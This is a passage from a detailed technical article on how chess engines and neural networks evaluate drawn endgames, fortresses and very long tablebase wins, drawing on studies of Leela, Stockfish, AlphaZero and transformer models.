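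Some of Stockfish's errors may therefore be by design. At a setting near the top of the range, the bonus should be small, but even a small bonus can change which move is played when the engine gives a winning move and a drawing move similar scores. Considering several candidates also weakens the engine. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that searching four lines instead of one lowers its strength by about 199 Elo points in version 15.1, the version Sadmine and colleagues used, in games with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move.

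The setting may also have had no effect. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* explains that the rating applies only if the user also turns on UCI_LimitStrength, which is off by default. Sadmine and colleagues don't mention this option. If they left it off, Stockfish played at full strength rather than at 2850.

The rating also doesn't carry over to play without search. Joost VandeVondele, who wrote the feature, calibrated it on whole games at a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). An engine set to 2837 came out at 2792 in those games, with a margin of about 51 points. Nobody calibrated the setting on single evaluations. Stockfish also has no policy head. Its network evaluates positions, so to pick a move "without search" it presumably has to compare the positions that its moves lead to, which lets it look one half-move further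 ahead than Lc0's raw policy.

For Lc0, the rating probably refers to the choice of network, which Sadmine and colleagues don't name. The Stockfish project warns against comparing Elo ratings from different groups of opponents, so the two engines may not be equally strong even though both are rated 2850.

The missing name matters because error rates differ widely between networks. In KQkq, Lc0's error rate is 0.96%, compared with 0.15% for the strong network that Haque tested in 2021 and 8.5% for the weak one. Pooling the two studies would therefore average the errors of different networks.

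### Evaluations of drawn positions

Average centipawn loss is the closest the study comes to measuring the value head, which these counts don't measure. It is the average drop in evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn, that a move causes. For four-piece positions that only one engine got wrong, the average was −408 when Lc0 erred and 282 when Stockfish did. Sadmine and colleagues take this as a sign that Lc0's evaluations are more accurate in the positions it gets wrong. But the standard deviations are 1,739 and 1,476, so a few very large swings may dominate both averages, and a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate evaluation.

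Users complained early on that Leela overrated drawn endgames. In a reply to Oreopoulos (2018), *Train for endgames separately*, Michael Simkin described games in the Top Chess Engine Championship in which Leela showed an advantage of two or three pawns in completely drawn endings. It had traded pieces from a much better middlegame because it evaluated the resulting endgame as winning. Simkin blamed the random moves in self-play. A draw often takes accurate defence, and a defender who regularly makes random moves will lose many drawn positions, so the network learns to predict a decisive result. This is another case of the expected result differing from the tablebase value, in endings where one side takes most of the risk. Simkin wrote in August 2018, before the project began rescoring its games, and gave no measurements.

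Leela drew a game of this kind against an engine called Pedone in another 2018 tournament. Leela had a king on b4, a rook on e7 and a pawn on a3 against a king on a2 and a light-squared bishop on d5. A poster called MikeGL reported in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018) that the position is a tablebase draw. The defender's nearest corner, a1, is dark, which makes it the safe corner in the rook-against-bishop draw, and the extra pawn doesn't change the result. MikeGL's evaluation of just over one pawn came from Stockfish, and the post doesn't include Leela's own evaluation, so the game can't count as a measured value error by Leela.

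The value head did make an error in the KPkr position from the previous section, where it rated the drawing move Kc3 at 0.914. Leela overrated the side with less material, a pawn against a rook, so this error doesn't support the idea that it simply counts material. The pawn was one step from promotion, which may have influenced the evaluation more than the rook did.

### The Ender networks

Dietrich Kappe tried to correct such evaluations through training. He trained his Ender networks only on endgames, through self-play from chosen positions with six-piece tablebases. In the thread *Leela endgame training?*, he explains that he gave 10% of the starting positions a random half-move clock between 0 and 99. Evaluations of drawn endgames then fell from around 2.5 to around 0.2, presumably in pawns.

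Kappe doesn't explain why this worked, but starting with the clock already advanced leaves the defender fewer moves in which to lose a drawn position. Suppose Black is defending a drawn ending with too many pieces for the tablebases and makes a losing move 1% of the time. If nobody captures anything or moves a pawn, Black has to survive 50 moves from a clock of 0 and loses about 40% of the games. From a clock of 80, only ten moves remain and Black loses about 10%. The later start therefore shifts the training labels for such positions towards a draw and gives the network more examples of an advantage that doesn't win.

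The change could make the network underrate real wins. A won position that needs 30 moves to make progress is also a draw if the clock starts at 80, and the network has to learn that the clock caused the draw. Kappe gives only rough figures for drawn endgames, with no number of positions and no matching figure for won ones, so a network that had simply moved all its evaluations towards zero would look equally good.

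Ender played well within its range. Kappe reports that Ender 62 won 144 games, lost 94 and drew 162 against a Leela network of the same size in a match from twelve-piece positions. Ender was much weaker with more pieces on the board because it had never trained on such positions. A later version covered up to 16 pieces. In *Ender128-80 Released*, Kappe explains that he collected positions the network misevaluated and made them more common in its training. He called this version the strongest Ender yet but gave no error rates from before and after this change.

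### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on chess networks bears on these errors only indirectly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) compares Leela's policy and value heads on puzzles. In the "forgotten" puzzles, where the policy misses the solution, the value head gave the player to move an average winning probability of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in puzzles that the policy solved. Yet in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head preferred the position after the correct move. It can therefore underrate a position until the correct move has been played. These puzzles reward finding a strong move, so they don't show whether the value head would recognise as readily that the weaker side can draw.

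*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) shows how a wrong evaluation can feed back into training. In one version of its program, a shallow search's evaluation of the position determined the result of games that reached a length limit. At the worst point, 27% to 32% of games reached the limit, and 36% to 38% of the positions accepted for training were labeled this way. The program was failing to finish won games, but drawn endings with unequal material are also likely to run long. If the network rated one of them as nearly won, the label would confirm the mistake. A full search at the cutoff improved the labels, though a search can make the same mistake as the network.

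No published study appears to have measured Leela's value head over a whole set of drawn endgames with unequal material. The wrong-coloured bishop ending would make a good test, because moving the bishop one square sideways changes the colour of its squares and often the result, while the material and nearly everything else stay the same. When the result does change, a network that relies on material would still give both positions similar values, whereas accurate values would be close to 1 for the win and 0 for the draw.

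Blass (2026), in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, complains that Stockfish is too good at recognising drawn endgames, often showing 0.00 even without tablebases. It then has no basis for choosing the draw that is hardest for a weaker opponent to hold. De Man adds that Stockfish stops probing once the position on the board is a tablebase draw, so that it can set problems for the opponent, while the tables still rule out losing moves. This helps only if the unaided evaluation differs between draws. If a value head gives a difficult draw 0.3 and an easy one 0.05, both scores are errors, but the engine can use the difference to choose the line in which the opponent is more likely to go wrong.

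## Fortresses

Some endgames with unequal material are draws because the stronger side can never break through. Chess players call the defender's set-up a *fortress*. People can often see quickly that such a position is closed, while engines may keep reporting a large advantage for the side with more pieces. Most fortresses have more than seven pieces, so the correct result has to come from a source other than a tablebase.

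### An exact definition

In *Formal definition of fortresses*, grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who has also tested Leela on fortresses, asked on a computer chess forum whether anyone had defined the term formally. The informal description he quotes lists common features: the stronger side has no useful pawn break and its king can't get in, while the defender always has a waiting move, so zugzwang never arises.

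A fortress can be defined exactly as a set of positions, all with the defender to move, in which the defender can hold out forever. This is possible if none of the positions is checkmate and if, in each one, the defender either is in stalemate or has a move after which every reply leads back into the set or to a known draw.

That alone is too broad, because positions that a tablebase does not list as lost for the defender meet both conditions, including level endgames that players would not call fortresses. The chess programmer H. G. Muller replied to Steingrimsson that his own endgame tables classify a draw as a fortress if the defender needs neither perpetual check nor a forced gain of material. If the attacker must also be ahead in material, the definition comes close to what players mean.

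A cursed win doesn't count as a fortress, since only the fifty-move rule saves the defender.

The wrong-coloured bishop ending from the previous section is a fortress with only four pieces. Suppose White has a light-squared bishop and a pawn on h6 or h7, and Black, to move, has a king on g7, g8, h7 or h8. From g7, g8 or h7, the black king can always go to h8. The bishop and pawn can't attack that square, and the white king could attack it only from a square next to the black king, which is illegal. From h8, Black either can move to one of the other three squares or is stalemated. If the pawn promotes, the black king captures the new piece at once.

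The KBPk tablebase must therefore list all these positions as draws. To mark the first of them as lost, a generator would need to have already marked another one as lost, which is a contradiction.

A fortress composed by P. Pechenkin in 1953 has seven pieces. White has a king on g2, knights on d2 and e4 and a pawn on h3, and Black has a king on g6, a queen on a1 and a pawn on h4. The black king can get no further than e2 or f4, and the queen alone can't take away the white king's squares in the corner. A lookup in the KNNPkqp table can check this analysis.

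### Why more search may not help

In one nine-piece position, White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. The pawns block each other completely. The black pawns stand on dark squares and the bishop moves on light ones, so it can never capture them.

White starts a bishop ahead and stays a bishop ahead in nearly every line. If a value head mistakenly rates all these positions at 0.9 for White, the average is 0.9 after ten simulations and may be much the same after ten million, because the added positions are misjudged in the same way.

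The search's average can fall only through simulations that reach the end of the game. But White can avoid stalemate and can put off a repetition by moving the bishop or king elsewhere, so the search treats both as avoidable. The fifty-move draw is 100 half-moves away when the count starts at zero. About 44% of the simulations would have to end in a draw to lower the average from 0.9 to 0.5.

Stockfish's search scores a position by its best line instead of an average, but the attacker still has the extra bishop in that line. In fortresses where the attacker has spare pawn moves or captures, each one resets the fifty-move count and delays the draw.

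Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, proposed treating an engine evaluation that stays high but stops rising with deeper search as a warning of a possible fortress. In a won position, the evaluation normally rises as the engine searches deeper, because it gets closer to winning more material or giving mate.

Guid and Bratko's main example is a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. Hazai, who was losing, offered his queen for a knight. Petrosian took it, and Hazai then sealed the position with his pawns. Petrosian, playing White, had a queen against a bishop but could not break through. Rybka, one of the strongest engines when they wrote, evaluated White's advantage at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves.

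Guid and Bratko repeated the test on twelve fortresses from *Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual*, using the engines Rybka and Houdini. The evaluations of all twelve stayed practically the same beyond a certain search depth.

Evaluations can also stop rising in a won position. An older version of Rybka gave every won KRk position the same score, 4.92, when it searched four or more half-moves ahead. At a depth of ten, it failed to win 19 of 100 games that started with mate in 16. Guid and Bratko did not run their test on a matching set of won positions, so nobody knows how often it would mistake a won position for a fortress.

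### Establishing the result without a tablebase

Exact proof is possible beyond seven pieces if the position is blocked enough. In the nine-piece example, black pawns protect e5 and f6, so the white king can't capture on either square. The only other target is g7, which White never gets to capture. Black's king can step from f8 to e7 or e8 and always return, because f8 is a dark square and the white king can't attack it without standing next to the black king. When the white king comes closer, Black can also use g8 and h8, and if White takes away the last free square, the game ends in stalemate.

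A proof like this is as reliable as a tablebase if it covers every move, including sacrifices. The impression that a position is closed is much weaker evidence. Guid and Bratko show another position from Dvoretsky's book in which White seems unable to break through but wins by giving up two of three remaining pawns, starting with g4. Rybka didn't recommend g4 in a normal search of up to 30 half-moves. When Guid and Bratko made Rybka calculate an exact score for every legal move, g4 ranked first from depth 17 onward.

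Many test positions come from composed studies and endgame books, which usually include the intended solution. These solutions are good evidence because other players have had years to look for mistakes in them, but they may give only the main line without showing why other moves fail. Positions that researchers compose for their own tests have been checked less, although some are so blocked that their result is easy to prove.

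A game's result is the weakest evidence of the three. A draw may mean that the attacker missed a win, or that the defender survived only because of the fifty-move rule. Petrosian and Hazai drew, but the position in which Hazai offered his queen was a win for White. Petrosian should have declined the queen and attacked Black's a-pawn with his king and knight. Labeling that position by the game's result would wrongly mark it as a draw.

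The result is more informative when a strong engine has tried for a long time to win. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes an April 2025 game in which Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish rated the position as an almost certain win. It later tried a rook sacrifice, which McShane calls the only try, but the fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves. McShane's explanation of why White's pieces had no way in is stronger evidence than the game's length, because it covers plans that Stockfish didn't try.

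### Leela's convolutional networks

In 2021, Steingrimsson tested several of Leela's convolutional networks on positions where the defender must find a move that leads into a fortress. He collected known fortresses and made variations by adding or removing pieces. *Diversifying AI* reports that even the best network did not solve every position after a million simulations, 1,250 times as many as Leela used per move in its T60 self-play.

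In many positions, Leela made a move error because the search gave the right move too few simulations to show that it worked. In others, it made a value error, choosing the correct move but evaluating the position incorrectly.

One of Steingrimsson's positions shows why such moves are hard to find. Black has a king on e8, a rook on h7, a bishop on c5, a knight on f8 and pawns on d6, f5 and g6. White has a king on g3, a queen on g8, a knight on h4 and pawns on d5, f4 and g5. Black draws by giving up the rook for the knight. After the white king recaptures, Black plays the bishop to d4, and the white queen has no safe square left.

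The policy head has to give some weight to a move that gives up a rook for a knight, and the value head has to score the position with the trapped queen as a draw. Otherwise the search may choose a losing move, much as it chose the wrong move in the KPkp pawn race.

Steingrimsson found that Leela did better when its search explored more widely. Results also improved when he considered several of its top moves and guided it through the stages of a solution. This suggests that Leela found some of the right moves but ranked them too low. The guided results don't measure how Leela would do unaided in a game, because the person guiding it has to know which moves to guide it towards.

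He also suggested that a group of differently trained networks might solve more fortresses than a single network could. Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this idea in *Diversifying AI*, where they also measured how AlphaZero evaluates fortresses.

### AlphaZero on Penrose positions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess position to show a difference between human and computer thinking. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three dark-squared bishops and five pawns, but the pawns shut in the queen and rooks. The bishops can't attack light squares, so White draws by keeping the king on those squares but loses if it steps onto a dark one.

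Zahavy and colleagues built a set of 53 positions from this one, a second Penrose position, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. The program had to evaluate each position, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. An answer within 0.25 of the true value counted as correct, so any answer from 0.25 to 0.75 was accepted for a drawn position. Only Pechenkin's position falls within the seven-piece tablebases.

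| Program | Search per position | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, shorter training | 1 million simulations | 3.64% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 1 million simulations | 40.88% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 100 million simulations | 45.28% |
| Stockfish 8 | 20 minutes | 32.23% |
| Stockfish 15 | 2 minutes | 42.30% |
| Stockfish 15 | 20 minutes | 56.60% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 2 minutes | 54.48% |
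| Crystal 4.1 | 20 minutes | 58.49% |

Better training helped AlphaZero far more than extra search did. Running a hundred times as many simulations added 4.4 percentage points, or about two positions. This fits the explanation above, in which the search keeps averaging the same wrong evaluation. Stockfish 15 gained more from extra time, about seven or eight positions.

Crystal is a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses. It was well ahead of Stockfish 15 after two minutes, but only about one position ahead after twenty minutes. Crystal's programmer could build in some of what AlphaZero had to learn, but even Crystal got more than 40% of the test positions wrong.

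All these scores look worse when compared with a program that answers "draw" every time, which would score 86.8%. By the published solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, five are wins and two are losses for the player to move. The set therefore mainly tests whether a program avoids overvaluing extra material, and is a poor test of whether it can tell a real fortress from one that can be broken.

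Some of the positions also have more bishops than normal play could produce, so failing on them would be a less serious weakness than failing on Pechenkin's position or the end of the Petrosian game.

The team of networks that Steingrimsson had suggested brought a modest improvement. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten players with different styles inside one network. At least one of them evaluated the position correctly in 54.72% of cases, compared with 45.28% for ordinary AlphaZero, but achieving that result in practice requires knowing which player to trust. When the program chose the player itself, it was correct in 49.69% of cases, slightly less often than its main player alone.

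### What the network learns from playing fortresses

Zahavy and colleagues then started half of AlphaZero's self-play games from their puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. With the shorter training, the score on the Penrose set rose from 3.64% to 96.23% (51 of 53 positions).

This is what one would expect if the main cause were a lack of examples. A solid fortress holds against almost any sequence of attacking moves and often gives the defender few chances to make a mistake, so self-play games from it should average close to a draw. If the network still rates it as won for the stronger side, most of the gap between that rating and a draw is prediction error, which more games from that position can reduce.

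Starting some games with the half-move clock at 20, 40, 60 or 80 instead of zero brought the score to 100%. Kappe had earlier used different half-move clocks for his Ender networks.

Because a high score on training positions doesn't show that the network has learned what a fortress is, Zahavy and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17. It got 15 right. However, many of the test positions were variations of training positions, and always answering "draw" would probably have scored about as well.

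In a harder version, AlphaZero trained on everything except the best-known Penrose position and its 16 variations. Its score on those 17 positions fell to two. Fifteen of them are draws, so AlphaZero hadn't learned to call every strange, blocked position a draw. It also hadn't learned an idea of a fortress general enough to apply to a new pawn structure.

In the original Penrose position, the AlphaZero version with the shorter training gave roughly equal probabilities to the legal moves. Its value head predicted a win for White, but its search predicted a loss. After training on the puzzles, it correctly rated king moves to light squares as draws and the others as losses. In a related position with only two legal moves, both of which draw, the value head predicted a win even before that training, but search corrected this to a draw. Search can therefore help in some fortresses, even if it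 makes no difference or does harm in others.

According to comments published with the set, a web version of Stockfish recognised the draw in the Penrose position when Black had only one dark-squared bishop, but not when Black had two. It also recognised the draw when three pawns replaced the second bishop, but not when a fourth pawn was added behind them. The fourth pawn gave Black almost no new moves, so the amount of material probably mattered more than the number of moves to search. These were informal checks with a weaker version of the engine, and the results may differ at full strength.

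### A transformer's success

The best-known result for a transformer is much more encouraging. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained CF-240M, a network with 243 million parameters, on 500 million self-play games from Leela-style training. They then gave it a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship.

CF-240M gave a probability of 92.8% to Kg7, which Monroe and Chalmers describe as the only drawing move. It put the chances of a win, draw and loss at 2.2%, 76.3% and 21.5%. Stockfish rated the same position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that +3 corresponds to a winning probability of over 99%.

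On the scale from −1 to 1, CF-240M's probabilities come to −0.19, against a correct value of 0. Without any search, it would pass the test used for AlphaZero. Both heads worked here, since the policy head found the correct move and the value head rated the position as a probable draw.

The evidence is only one position, which Monroe and Chalmers chose to illustrate their network's strengths. Leela played the game using their earlier transformer with 190 million parameters, not CF-240M, and Leela's search helped it reach the fortress. The draw supports the evaluation, but it can't show that every other move would have lost.

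In a second position that Monroe and Chalmers examine, Black can trap a white rook behind White's own pawn on b2, and CF-240M gives the trapping move a probability of 37%. When the pawn is removed, the trap no longer works, and the probability drops to 4.76%. They report no similar change to the fortress. Opening one path for the attacking king, for example, would show whether the network reacts to the features that make the fortress hold.

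Leela also had successes with fortresses before it moved to transformers. *Leela saw this endgame fortress in 16 ply ahead*, by Nay Lin Tun, describes a January 2021 game in which Leela reportedly found a fortress 16 half-moves in advance and drew with Stockfish. One good example from each period can't show that the newer networks handle fortresses better, although some improvement is likely because they are stronger players.

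Leela held two queen-against-rook fortresses in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's season 27, and Stockfish rated one of them as winning for a while, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Very large disagreements between the two engines have become quite rare in recent finals, according to the same report. Stockfish won the match with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws, so an engine can misjudge some fortresses and still be stronger overall.

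### Tests that remain to be done

No published test appears to have run Leela's transformers on a whole set of fortresses. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a newer design, which adjusts how strongly squares influence each other according to the position, on playing strength, predicting human moves and interpretability. The paper notes that connections between distant squares are weaker when the pawns are locked. Locked pawns also keep many attackers out of a fortress. The design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from judging closed positions better.

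The Stockfish results are also out of date. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17 and has a new network that takes threats between pieces as input. The newest version in the Penrose test was 15. (Transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations raise a further question, since their training labels may treat some fortresses as wins.)

Anyone with a current network could repeat the Penrose test, because *Diversifying AI* lists all 53 positions with their solutions. Scoring the 46 draws separately from the seven wins and losses would distinguish a network that recognises fortresses from one that gives less weight to extra material. Pairs of nearly identical positions with different results would be especially useful. In one pair, removing a black bishop from the drawn position lets the white king in and turns the draw into a win.

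## Very long forced wins

In a very long forced win, hundreds of moves may pass before the first capture. The stronger side is still making progress during those moves, unlike in a fortress, which is a draw because the stronger side can never make any. To convert a long forced win, the value head has to evaluate the position as won, the policy head or the search has to find the winning move when there is only one, and the moves have to bring mate closer.

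### The record wins

The longest known forced mate with six pieces takes 262 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position in which the stronger side needs 517 moves to force a winning capture. In 2012 the Lomonosov tablebases, computed at Moscow University, showed a seven-piece mate in 549 moves. Bourzutschky announced the current eight-piece record of 584 moves in 2022.

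| Pieces | Endgame | Moves to a winning capture or promotion | Moves to mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | KQNkrbn | 517 | 545 |
| 7 | KQPkrbn | 6 | 549 |
| 8 | KRBBPkqp | 584 | 592 |

The two seven-piece records are really the same endgame. *Eight-piece tablebases* explains that Bourzutschky counts moves to the winning capture, while the Lomonosov site counts moves to mate. Mate takes 545 moves from Bourzutschky's position. In the 549-move position, White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, reaching KQNkrbn with about 543 moves left. Bourzutschky prefers his measure because a few captures or promotions at the start can lengthen a mate without making it harder.

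In the eight-piece record, White has a king on c3, a rook on a8, bishops on c1 and e3 and a pawn on h2, and Black has a king on d1, a queen on h4 and a pawn on h3. Both bishops move on dark squares, so one of them must be a promoted pawn. Blass's *8-piece endgame tablebases* quotes a line in which the capture comes on move 584 and mate on move 592. The 584 moves are only 13% more than the seven-piece record of 517, though people had speculated that eight pieces would bring a mate in over 1,000 moves. A longer win may still turn up, because nobody has generated the full eight-piece tables.

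All three of these wins are cursed. The 517-move win takes 1,034 half-moves to reach its first capture, and the fifty-move rule allows 100. In the eight-piece position the two pawns block each other, so neither can move and reset the count. The promotion in the 549-move win resets it, but the ending that follows also takes far too long. For seven-piece endgames with pawns, revoof reports that a winning pawn advance can require a wait of up to 656 half-moves, so that win is also cursed.

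A network that rated these positions as draws would therefore be correct under the normal rules. Leela's self-play games follow the fifty-move rule, so its value head should learn to predict a draw. A study that counted cursed wins as wins would wrongly record a large value error. Nobody appears to have published Leela's evaluations of the record positions, and the best evidence on long wins comes from a smaller endgame.

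### The first of 66 moves

The longest win that Haque tested is in KQRkq. White has a king on b2, a queen on a8 and a rook on a2, and Black has a king on c7 and a queen on d2, which is giving check. With perfect play White mates in 131 half-moves, on White's 66th move. (There is a KQRkq win one move longer, but White's first move in it is forced.)

White has four legal moves, all with the king. Kb3 and Kb1 win, Ka3 draws, and Ka1 loses to Qc1 mate. Both heads ranked Kb3 first, and the search also chose it. Haque concludes that Leela clearly distinguished a winning move from the drawing and losing ones, even though the win is so long.

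This is a good result, but a player choosing at random would also have kept the win half the time, since two of the four moves win. The search visited Ka1, the worst move, only twice and did not find the mate until simulation 1,276. This did no harm because both heads already ranked Ka1 last.

Most importantly, Haque tested only this first decision. White still has 65 moves to find, and Leela's correct choice here is little evidence that it would play the later positions correctly. In a much shorter KQRkq win, the one of 43 half-moves described earlier, Leela's search switched from a winning move to a drawing one.

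### Sixty-six decisions in a row

Haque's error rates for won KQRkq positions give a rough idea of how hard the whole win might be. The raw policy goes wrong in 1.137% of them, and Leela with 1,600 simulations in 0.011%. If every move carried the same risk, independently of the others, the chances of playing 66 moves without an error would be

raw policy: (1 − 0.01137)^66 ≈ 0.47

1,600 simulations: (1 − 0.00011)^66 ≈ 0.99

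The raw policy would spoil the win in about half of attempts, while the search would almost always keep it. At the same rates over 517 moves, the policy would keep the win about 0.3% of the time and the search about 94%.

These figures are only illustrative, because errors in a real game are not independent. Consecutive positions in a long win are similar, so a network that errs in one is likely to err in several. Suppose that the raw policy errs on 11.37% of moves in a tenth of all long wins and never errs in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1.137%, but it plays 66 moves without an error in about 90% of the wins instead of 47%.

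Haque also sampled positions uniformly from the tablebase, but a game doesn't visit them uniformly. A game that starts at the deepest win spends dozens of moves at great depths, where Leela's errors after a search tended to be more common, so 99% would be too optimistic. On the other hand, the sample leaves out positions in which every legal move gives the same result. A real game may pass through some of these, and White can't go wrong there.

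The number 66 is a minimum, reached only if White always plays the fastest winning move. A program that plays slower moves will have more decisions to make. The calculation also leaves out the fifty-move rule, under which a mate in 66 is a win only if a capture comes early enough. Playing out a few hundred long wins against a defender that uses a tablebase would answer the question better than refining the formula.

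### Plaskett's puzzle

Shorter wins can also be hard to find. Plaskett's puzzle is an endgame study that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal solved it. The original has a flaw that lets Black escape mate, although White still wins. Moving a black knight from g5 to h8 fixes the flaw, and White mates in 15 moves.

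With 13 pieces on the board, the puzzle is far outside the tablebases. White starts with Nf6+, brings the knight to h5 and then plays Bc2+, which lets the black king take the knight. White is already behind in material, and the reward comes only at the end of the line. The positions along the way give a network little evidence that White is winning.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Leela and Stockfish 14 on the corrected puzzle. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. Its policy head assigned a prior of 7.4% to the winning move, Nf6+, and 15.8% to the capture Nxe3. Leela spent 92.5% of its search on Nxe3 and evaluated Nf6+ at −5.60 pawns, a 4.9% chance of winning.

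Stockfish found the mate at a nominal depth of 37 half-moves, after about 24 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor. It was slow too, which Maharaj and colleagues attribute to its searching unpromising moves less deeply. They conclude that a broad, efficient search may still be the most robust approach.

Leela may have stopped its original search only a little short of finding the mate. When Maharaj and colleagues played Nf6+ for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. In Leela's original search of 60 million positions, 7.4%, or about 4.4 million, came after Nf6+. If that share had stayed the same, Leela would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million positions in total. This estimate assumes that both searches explored the line in the same way, which they may not have done.

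The puzzle therefore tests whether a search will keep examining a move that its network rates poorly. It is a single position, chosen because it is hard, and it doesn't show how Leela handles a win that takes 66 quiet moves. There appears to be no published retest with Leela's transformer networks.

### When every move wins

Even a program that recognises every win and never plays a move that gives up a win can fail to make progress. If the value head gives every winning move about 0.99, whether it leads to mate in 10 moves or in 60, the search at each move chooses between them almost entirely by the priors and small random differences between the values.

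Better evaluations can make this worse. A network trained on its own unfinished or spoiled wins might rate a mate in 10 at 0.98 and a mate in 60 at 0.85, because it fails more often from further away, and that difference points towards mate. Once rescoring has labeled both positions as wins, the difference disappears. (Transformers that choose between moves by predicted value run into the same ties.)

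The fifty-move rule limits how long an engine can play aimlessly in a won position. Leela's network takes the half-move clock as an input, so its evaluation can fall as the limit approaches, and users of the early rescored networks reported that Leela often shuffled until the limit was near and then won. This delay is riskier in long wins. If White needs 10 moves to force the next capture, it has 40 to spare, but if it needs 48, it has only two.

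In the April 2020 discussion begun by 123, Kappe listed three remedies. The first was to hand the game to a conventional engine near the end, as the program Scorpio did with nine pieces left. The second was a small bonus for extra material and pawn pushes, which he had tried in an early version of Leela with "semi-pleasing" results. The third was a new network output that predicts how long the game will last. glbchess64 warned that earlier attempts to make Leela's endgames look better had made them less effective.

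### The moves-left head

Version 0.25 of Lc0 introduced this output, the *moves-left head* (Lc0, 2020). The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce shuffling. They also planned to use it for time management and in self-play, so that later networks would learn from more purposeful games.

In the conference paper on the Alberta tests, Haque (2021) describes the moves-left head as predicting the number of half-moves left in the current game. It forecasts how long Leela will take, which can differ from the DTM just as the value head's forecast can differ from the tablebase value. If Leela usually shuffles for 60 half-moves before winning a certain ending, an accurate prediction will include those 60.

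The prediction enters the search through the bonus for shorter games mentioned earlier, which applies once Q passes 0.80. (When Leela is losing, the bonus favours longer games instead.) According to Leela Chess Zero, the basic size of the bonus is

slope × (expected change in game length), up to a fixed maximum

and further factors scale it according to Q. The published list gives the default slope as 0.00. That is presumably a rounded figure, since a slope of exactly zero would switch the bonus off.

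For the final of season 21 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the Lc0 project used a slope of 0.0088 and a maximum of 0.1, about three times the default maximum. At that slope, a move that shortens the expected game by ten half-moves gets 0.088, and one that shortens it by more than about eleven gets the full 0.1.

A bonus of this size can put a move ahead of one with a higher Q. Suppose Leela estimates that a game will last another 50 half-moves. One move has a Q of 0.97 and leaves that estimate unchanged, while another has a Q of 0.93 and cuts it to 40. Ignoring the extra scaling, the second move scores 1.018 with the tournament settings, which puts it ahead of the first, but only 0.96 with the default maximum of 0.03. If both moves win, the tournament settings save time. But Leela sometimes rates a drawn position above 0.9, as it did in the KPkr example, and then the larger bonus could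 turn a win into a draw.

There is little evidence on how well the head works. In *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson, a regular participant in Leela's forums, wrote that it didn't appear to add playing strength but did tend to reduce the "trolling" that Leela was known for. He gave no figures. It is plausible that the head shortens games without adding strength, since Leela usually still wins when it plays aimlessly in a won position. The head could matter more in endings close to the fifty-move limit, but these are too rare to noticeably affect an overall rating.

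The Alberta error counts treat every winning move as correct, so they leave out moves that keep the win but increase the distance to mate. Haque suggests studying these moves. Nobody seems to have done this for Leela, but a recent experiment with much simpler networks includes a measurement of this kind.

### Can a single pass mate perfectly?

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked out every network weight from the rules of the game, and the networks received no training. Two of the ten networks play chess endgames, KRk and KQk, and choose each move in a single pass without search. They apply rules in order of priority, such as giving mate if possible, avoiding stalemate and confining the enemy king.

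Garrido Merchán checked the networks on every legal position with White to move, using tables generated for the purpose. Each network then played 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the worst reply for the network.

| | KRk | KQk |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Longest win with perfect play | 16 moves | 10 moves |
| Found mate in one when available | 84.9% | 100% |
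| Chose a move that shortened the win | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Games won | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5% of games. The queen network never gave stalemate or lost its queen in any position or game. Those are the only ways to spoil a win in KQk, so it made no move errors by the definition used for Leela. It still failed to mate within 30 moves in 90.87% of its games.

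This is partly because this network receives only the current position. If the position recurs, the network plays the same move, and a defender who can keep repeating the cycle will never be mated. Leela's network also receives the previous positions and the half-move clock, which give it a chance to break the cycle.

Despite these results, a single pass can express perfect mating play in both endgames. In a separate attempt, Claude Opus 5 built a second version of each network that reads the distance to mate from a table stored in its weights. That version forces mate from every position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. Claude Opus 5's networks without the table could force mate against every defence from only 8.66% of KRk positions and 29.16% of KQk positions.

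Storing the answers works because these two endgames are small. By Haque's count, KQRkq has about 122 million legal positions, and the seven-piece endgames have over 400 trillion. No network could hold an entry for each of those, so it would need rules that each cover many positions. Language models reasoning from the rules of chess didn't find such rules in the experiment, but that doesn't show they are impossible to find, and training might do better.

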